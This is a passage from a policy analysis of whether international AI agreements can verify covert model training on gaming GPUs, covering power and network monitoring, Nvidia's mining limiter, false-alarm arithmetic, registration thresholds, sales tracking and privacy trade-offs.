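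If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recordings, the monitor may later classify training as normal. Inspectors would therefore have to control the machine during the recording and occasionally run known training on it to check that the alarm still works. They would also have to record on several days, because in one check, a monitor based on recordings from a single day falsely flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

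### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia once tried to detect a specific workload on GeForce cards in millions of homes. In February 2021, when miners were buying up cards that players wanted, it announced that the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. In May it extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, which it labeled "Lite Hash Rate". The limited RTX 3080 made fewer than 50 million mining attempts per second, down from about 95 million on earlier cards.

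Miners recovered part of the speed lost to the limiter in 2021 and nearly all of it by May 2022. The limiter no longer had a purpose after Ethereum mining ended that September.

Nvidia had advantages that an inspector would lack. It designed the chip and wrote the driver, and it had to recognize only one well-known calculation, whereas AI training takes many forms and developers change them all the time. But limiting was also harder than monitoring, because the limiter had to slow the card automatically on a machine that nobody from Nvidia would ever visit. A monitor only has to report readings, and if an owner switches it off, inspectors can see the gap and ask about it.

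The dates are still useful for checking old stock, since an RTX 3080 made before May 2021 has no limiter.

### Whose readings to trust

Inspectors can choose among several sources of readings. Those that are harder for the owner to falsify generally require more access.

| Source | What it shows | Main weakness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver readings and the owner's logs | Power, memory and utilization of each card | The owner controls the software | A program on each host machine |
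| Meter at the wall plug | Total power of one machine | It can't separate the cards inside | One meter for each power lead |
| Sensor on the card's power cable | Fast changes in one card's current | It misses power drawn through the slot | An open machine and one sensor per card |
| Network monitor | Data sent between machines | It can't see training inside one machine | The network cables and a guarded site |

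Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold only if the owner can't alter the readings. They propose hardware that protects the readings inside the chip, signs them so that nobody can substitute others, and checks that the monitoring program is genuine. The GeForce cards already in use weren't built to do this.

A wall meter is a cheap, partial check for disguised work. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 into a consumer smart plug and compared the plug's power readings with those from the card's driver. In undisguised AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts. In several of the disguised runs it used 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise kept the main processor busy. The card's own readings didn't include this extra power.

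Total electricity use is much weaker evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates from tests on A100s that, in the worst case, a power record alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity.

The most ambitious proposal, from Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, is to put monitors on the network cables between machines. The monitors copy the traffic and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data on site. Later, inspectors pick some records at random, and the owner must enter them into an isolated computer system. The system checks them against the hashes, reruns the work and tells inspectors only what both sides agreed beforehand it would reveal,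 such as whether the machines were training a model.

The design has not been built yet, and Cankaya wrote it for AI data centers. An AI model's prompts and answers take up little space, and a computer can rerun them. A game would be much harder to rerun because it depends on the exact moment of every button press. Its video would also take up far more space. The streaming company in the earlier example, with 6,000 sessions on average, sends out about 1.3 million GB of video a day. For such a company, inspectors might do better to record only how much data each machine sends and where it goes.

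### Trade secrets and players' privacy

Rahman and Tajdari consider driver readings privacy-preserving because they don't contain a company's models, customer files or game code. The readings still show how busy a business is, which a competitor would like to know. A streaming company's readings would reveal its peak hours and idle capacity, and a render farm's might show that a studio was behind schedule.

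Faster measurements can reveal much more. Rahman and Tajdari mention that researchers have worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's parameters and users' text. An owner could therefore reasonably refuse to let inspectors take such recordings off-site. Instead, a sealed device at the site could run the classifier, report the result and delete the raw readings.

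Players have a separate interest in privacy. In an internet café, the power record of one computer shows when someone used it and for how long, and the café's customer records may show who it was. A network monitor at a streaming company could record players' internet addresses, and the traffic may include voice chat. Inspectors don't need this personal information to find out whether a card is training a model. They could replace seat and machine numbers with random codes, and ask for the real numbers only after an alarm.

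### Thousands of cheap host machines

Cankaya expects that monitoring will have to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a server with eight H100s, 1% of the price of the GPUs alone is $2,000 to $3,200. A café computer with an RTX 4070 costs about $1,180 at the price Haima gives, so 1% is $12 and 10% is $118. A smart plug costs less than $118, but laboratory sensors cost more.

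The sensors could become cheaper. Gargiulo and Kulp took about 10 million measurements per second, but their classifier was still 94.6% accurate with 38,000 per second. That is slightly less than the sampling rate of a music CD, so ordinary audio electronics might be fast enough.

The volume of data is another reason to analyze it on site. Kimpson's sensor produced about 35 GB a day for one GPU, which would be 350,000 GB a day for 10,000 cards. Nine driver readings a second produce only about 3 MB per card per day.

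Inspectors wouldn't need a working sensor in every machine if the owner couldn't tell which machines had one. They could attach identical sealed boxes to all 1,250 servers at a site and put sensors in 125 of the boxes, chosen at random. The Tsinghua team trained its model on up to 96 cards, or 12 servers. A run of that size would have about a 72% chance of including at least one server with a sensor. The boxes would need protection from tampering, and inspectors would have to move the sensors from time to time.

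They are harder to guard than to buy. Cankaya assumes that someone monitors who enters the building and which devices they touch, which is possible at a large data center but not at a café where customers sit next to the computers all day. For cafés, inspectors would probably have to settle for driver readings, along with smart plugs and surprise visits at randomly selected sites.

Researchers would first need to measure GeForce cards running the games, streaming software and renderers that people use, including games with AI features turned on. They could do much of this with the equipment they already have. Until they do, inspectors can't know how often the measurements would wrongly flag an honest game-streaming company.

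## Why counting cards proves little, and which rules could do better

A complete count of a country's gaming cards would set an upper limit on how much training they could do. That limit might be low enough to rule out a violation in a country with very few cards, but it won't be in a large country, because 10 million RTX 4060s have the nominal computing capacity of about 610,000 H100s.

A high count doesn't show that anyone has trained a model either. Owning gaming cards is common and lawful, and an owner with a real civilian use for them can still use them to train models. Owners can also switch the cards to a different use much faster than they can buy or sell them, and many small holdings can add up to a large one. These points aren't equally strong, and some apply to data center GPUs too.

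### Testing the argument

Only small stocks of gaming cards are common. A café with 200 of them is unremarkable, but 20,000 RTX 4090s in one building would have more than ten times the rendering speed of the whole Render Network in January 2026. A stock that large justifies a visit, and so would a few hundred data center GPUs.

A count can also be enough if the agreement limits ownership itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors checking a cap on computing capacity need only the owners' declarations and a search for hidden clusters, because it doesn't matter what the chips are doing. That is practical for data center GPUs, which are mostly in a limited number of large buildings. It would be less practical for gaming cards, because inspectors would have to count the ones in people's homes.

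A civilian use rules out AI training only during the hours when it occupies the cards. A game-streaming company that needs every card on its busiest evening may have thousands idle before dawn, while a render farm with a long queue may have none. Owners of data center GPUs can also serve chatbot users by day and train at night, but they have usually declared AI work already, so an inspector can start by asking which models they run. With gaming cards, the inspector may spend weeks confirming that a company's players exist and still not know how the company uses the cards at night.

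Changing a card's use can take an afternoon. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips and would update their registers of covered clusters every 90 days. Five 17.6-day runs like the Tsinghua team's would fit between two updates without making any entry in the register wrong. Data center GPUs usually come with fast links, so they are easier to switch to training than gaming cards on a slow network. A count is therefore even less useful for tracking how data center GPUs are used, and the draft requires continuous monitoring as well as a register.

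Counting cards fails when a cluster is split into small holdings. Thirty-seven RTX 5090s are just under the draft's threshold, and 100 offices with 37 each would have 3,700, or about 1,570 H100-equivalents. If all the cards trained one model at 10% of their 16-bit peak, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in five months. At 1%, which is more realistic over ordinary internet connections, they would need four years. Together the offices would form one covered cluster under the draft, but an inspector who visited any one of them would find a lawful stock.

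Scher and colleagues acknowledge that small clusters are hard to find. They expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and clusters of 100 by about day 100. They don't expect clusters of 16 to be registered until the second year, although the draft allows only 120 days, and they don't expect single chips to be registered at all. One hundred H100-equivalents is about 240 RTX 5090s, so a reasonably complete count is plausible for stocks of several hundred cards but doubtful for smaller ones.

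### Five cheats among 5,000 sites

Inspectors who can't rely on a count need to test how sites use their cards, and even a good test produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. In this invented example, 5,000 sites have declared civilian uses for their gaming cards, and five of them are secretly training models. A test catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites:

Cheats flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

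Honest sites flagged: 4,995 × 0.05 = about 250

The test flags about 254 sites, and fewer than 2% of them are cheating. At New START's pace of 18 inspections a year, inspectors would need 14 years to visit all 254.

A second test can narrow the list. The table assumes that both tests have the same error rates and that inspectors apply the second only to sites the first flagged. The numbers are averages, so they include fractions of a site.

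| | Cheating sites | Honest sites | Share that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declared sites | 5 | 4,995 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first test | 4.5 | 250 | 1.8% |
| Also flagged by an independent second test | 4.05 | 12.5 | 24% |
| Also flagged by a second test that repeats half of the first test's false alarms | 4.05 | 125 | 3% |

With an independent second test, inspectors have about 17 sites left to investigate, and roughly one in four is cheating. But they miss about a fifth of cheats, which pass at least one of the tests. If inspectors instead ran both tests everywhere and investigated any site that failed either one, they would catch 99% of cheats but would also have to investigate nearly 490 honest sites.

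The 24% figure holds only if an honest site that failed the first test is no more likely than other honest sites to fail the second. This is hard to achieve when both tests use the operator's records. Suppose one test compares a streaming company's cards with its session logs, and the other compares them with its customer invoices. The same billing software may produce both the logs and the invoices, so an honest company that keeps careless records could fail both tests. If half of the wrongly flagged sites also fail the second test, only 3% of the sites that fail both are cheats.

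Shared records also help a dishonest operator. An operator who forges session logs can produce matching invoices, so one who passes the first test will probably pass the second. Records from outsiders, such as banks and telecom companies, reduce this problem.

Outside records and the inspectors' own sensors can still lead to the same wrong conclusion. A protein simulation that runs across several machines may resemble training in both its power draw and its network traffic, so accurate readings of both would wrongly flag a truthful laboratory. The inspectors should also check a different kind of evidence, such as whether the laboratory has the simulation results it claims.

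Choosing carefully which sites to test also helps. If sales records had already narrowed the list to 200 sites, including all five cheating sites, the first test would flag only about 14, and nearly a third of those would be cheating.

A flag should therefore lead to questions before penalties. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then investigating the site or activity more closely. If doubts remain, inspectors could demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause, and eventually impose partial penalties. Past arms control agreements had standing commissions where experts from both sides could settle ambiguous cases, and operators of gaming cards would probably need such a commission often.

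### Evidence that doesn't depend on the count

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checks on declared uses and checks for undeclared ones. Inspectors have to establish that the declared work took place and that the rules allow it. To rule out undeclared uses, they also have to account for the remaining time on known chips and look for hidden chips. A count helps mainly with that last task. A cheat will look for the weakest check, so even a perfect count adds little protection if inspectors can't tell what the known cards do outside their declared work.

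Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence. The three technical ones are security features built into the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. All six were designed for activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips for months, so applying them to gaming cards takes some judgment.

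Existing GeForce cards lack the necessary security features, and cafés are poor places for the other devices. Whistleblowers look more promising because they don't depend on the type of card. Under one proposal, an operator would regularly send employees to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the operator couldn't tell who had reported something.

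A whistleblower program works best when many people know about the training. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Meta listed 529 for its Llama 3 models. But a handful of engineers could modify a published model on a few hundred gaming cards, and nobody else at the site might understand what they were doing. So the program works least well for small training runs, which are also the hardest to find by counting cards.

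Inspectors could also ask owners to move work unrelated to AI to chips that are poor at training, as Baker and colleagues suggest. A render farm could use ordinary processors for its largest scenes, and a miner could switch to a coin that can be mined with specialized chips. Inspectors would then not need to monitor those jobs, although the jobs might become slower or more expensive. A game-streaming company couldn't do this because its games need graphics cards.

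*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) examines what states could verify under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One assumption is that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centers would need checking too. The paper concludes that states can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

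In one of their schemes, data centers would install purpose-built monitoring hardware. The parties would also set up a separate data center, examined by both sides, to analyze the sensitive information without revealing it to either. A hall of 10,000 gaming cards could in principle use the same scheme, but it offers little help with today's stocks because the hardware still has to be developed and installed.

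### Should an agreement cover gaming cards?

MIRI's publications differ on whether GPUs outside data centers need monitoring. Its *Summary* of its verification research, published in March 2026, says that most are not yet powerful enough to require it, but that states will eventually have to change what they monitor as algorithms improve. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already covers any chips that someone could configure for AI, once a set of them exceeds the threshold.

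These positions are closer than they seem. The March article is about most individual chips, which leaves room for exceptions, while the draft is about sets of chips. The article also condenses a paper from November 2024, two months before the RTX 5090 went on sale. But the difference matters for a warehouse of 20,000 RTX 4090s, which the draft would count as about 6,700 H100-equivalents and a rule that ignored GPUs made for personal computers would not count at all.

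IAPS recommends that US export rules keep the distinction between data center GPUs and other chips for now, because it knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't work around. It wants the Bureau of Industry and Security to replace the distinction eventually and, until then, to monitor where consumer GPUs go and whether buyers use them for large AI jobs.

That is sensible for exports, where officials decide before the buyer has used the chip. It is less useful to an inspector, because "designed or marketed" for data centers describes what the seller intended. An inspector has to judge what the current holder is doing, perhaps after two resales and a rebuild.

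The best argument for leaving gaming cards out is that they are slow and conspicuous at scale. Matching the nominal capacity of 10,000 H100s takes about 23,600 RTX 5090s, which draw up to 13.6 megawatts, compared with about 7 for the H100s, excluding host machines and cooling. The real difference would be larger, because the gaming cards would lose more time waiting for each other. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center of this size. IAPS also expected massive legal imports of consumer GPUs to provoke new US restrictions.

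There is also a civil liberties argument. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing outside their proposal partly because checking it could mean intruding on consumer hardware, and they see this limit as a possible safeguard against government overreach. But they define a large cluster by its computing power, so their reasoning applies much better to the owner of one gaming PC than to the owner of a hall with 20,000 cards.

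However, slow cards only have to reach the agreement's limit, and training takes fewer operations over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a cluster would need only a twenty-seventh of the computing power to train an equally capable model. The draft's threshold would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6, or fewer than two RTX 5090s.

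At that point, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and say it would be morally undesirable. They would instead restrict research on more efficient training, including methods that spread a training run across many sites. So the draft protects the privacy of PC owners partly by limiting what AI researchers may study. The threefold estimate is a historical average, and the trend may not continue, but without some limit on research, any fixed threshold for cards is likely to become too high.

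Purchases have grown as well. Chinese companies bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026 despite export restrictions. Exempting gaming cards could increase demand further, because it would give cheats a reason to choose them. MIRI warns that monitoring large data centers similarly gives cheats a reason to spread training over many smaller ones.

The skeptics are right about individual owners, and probably right that gaming cards won't produce the world's most advanced models. But if an agreement sets a low limit on training, neither point justifies exempting a large stock of these cards. A rule that covers large collections and exempts single cards is more defensible, though it would still need to define "large" and set out the owner's obligations.

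### Six rules compared

The table compares the main options. An agreement could combine several of them.

| Rule | What it catches | Whom it burdens | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt gaming cards | Only violations on other chips | No owner of gaming cards | Training moves to the exempt cards |
| Register large stocks at one site | Undeclared server halls and warehouses | Operators of large sites, and cafés if the limit is low | Owners can split stocks, and an accurate entry doesn't show use |
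| Track bulk sales | Large new purchases, including those for hidden sites | Card makers, distributors and PC builders | It misses old cards, resales and many small purchases |
| Monitor continuously above a certain size | Changes of use between visits | Operators and their customers | False alarms, and too few inspectors or sensors |
| Require holders to explain their cards | Surplus cards and unexplained card-hours | Honest holders with poor records | Forged records, and honest owners who can't prove what they didn't do |
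| Change future cards | Training on new cards | Everyone who buys one, including players | Old cards remain in use, and owners may defeat the restriction |

The usefulness of **registration** depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 500 RTX 5090s would exempt nearly every café, but at the speed the Tsinghua team reached on its fast network, 500 cards would hit the draft's limit for further training in 12 days. At 1% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is plausible on a slow network, they would take three years.

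A single card limit therefore can't be both fair to cafés and strict with training clusters. The parties could set a limit of a few dozen cards for machines with fast links to one another and several hundred for machines on an ordinary office network. They would have to measure each machine's connection separately instead of adding the connections together, as the draft does. An owner below the higher limit would also have to report any upgrade to a fast network.

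**Sales tracking** complements registration because the records come from someone other than the operator. IAPS notes that a handful of US companies dominate the market for consumer GPUs. It proposes that these companies check buyers carefully as a condition of their export exceptions, and that they avoid distributors that seem likely to supply data centers. For an AI agreement, sellers should add up each buyer's purchases over a year, since small orders fall below the draft's limit for monitoring sales.

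Inspectors could trace a random sample of gaming cards instead of every one. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this for AI chips, following the sampled chips from the factory to their destruction, possibly with an exemption for small users. Suppose that 100,000 of the 20 million gaming cards sold in a year had gone to a hidden site. Inspectors who could trace 600 randomly chosen cards would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the hidden cards. But many cards could be traced only to a shop that sold them to an unknown player. One missing card would therefore mean very little, though 50 missing cards from the same distributor would be enough reason to visit that distributor.

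Governments already use **continuous monitoring** in industries where they consider the risk high enough. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. The same arrangement at the 5,000 sites in the false-alarm example would take 10,000 inspectors. The draft allows methods to vary by cluster, depending on how likely each is to be used for AI, so inspectors could concentrate on sites with fast internal networks.

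Another, much harsher provision requires owners to switch off AI hardware if inspectors can't get enough assurance about how it is being used. Since researchers have yet to test their sensors on game streaming, the draft, if read strictly, could force honest streaming companies to close as soon as it took effect.

A limit on network speed would be a gentler alternative. The draft would let authorities restrict the connections between chips so that they can run models but not easily train them. Streaming companies and most render farms would lose little. The limit would slow training considerably, although training methods such as DiLoCo would reduce this effect. The limit would also harm some scientific clusters, which would need an exception in return for closer monitoring.

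**Putting the burden of proof on the holder** solves the problem inspectors faced at Al Hakam, where Iraq controlled most of the evidence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. But an honest company that can show what its cards did may be unable to show that they did nothing else. A café owner, for example, is unlikely to have last year's activity records for every computer.

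The agreement should therefore specify in advance which records holders must keep, and should not require records from earlier periods. Once the requirement takes effect, a company would have to explain its surplus cards and idle hours. If it didn't, inspectors could check it more closely without treating the missing explanation as proof of training. Holders of small stocks could keep simpler records, since a detailed log for 50 cards may cost more than it is worth.

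**Changing future cards** would put the smallest burden on inspectors but could affect every player. IAPS wants manufacturers to make consumer GPUs more distinct from data center GPUs. The draft suggests considering restrictions on research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. MIRI also discusses chips that can run finished models but not train them. A graphics card is harder to restrict this way because games and rendering programs use the same matrix units as AI training.

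Manufacturers already have a commercial reason to separate the two products, since businesses that can't use gaming cards have to buy more expensive ones. IAPS warned that this could change if consumer GPUs became their only way to sell to China's large AI market. Since the Chinese purchases of 2026, manufacturers have had an actual incentive not to separate them.

Any restriction would also take years to have much effect. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring features that could withstand a capable state to take two to five years to develop, and manufacturers would then have to build and sell the new cards. Even then, a restriction may not last, as Nvidia's mining limiter showed. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s because of a security flaw would cost $120 billion. Gaming cards are cheaper, but there are many more of them, and most are in the homes of people who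 have no reason to give them up.
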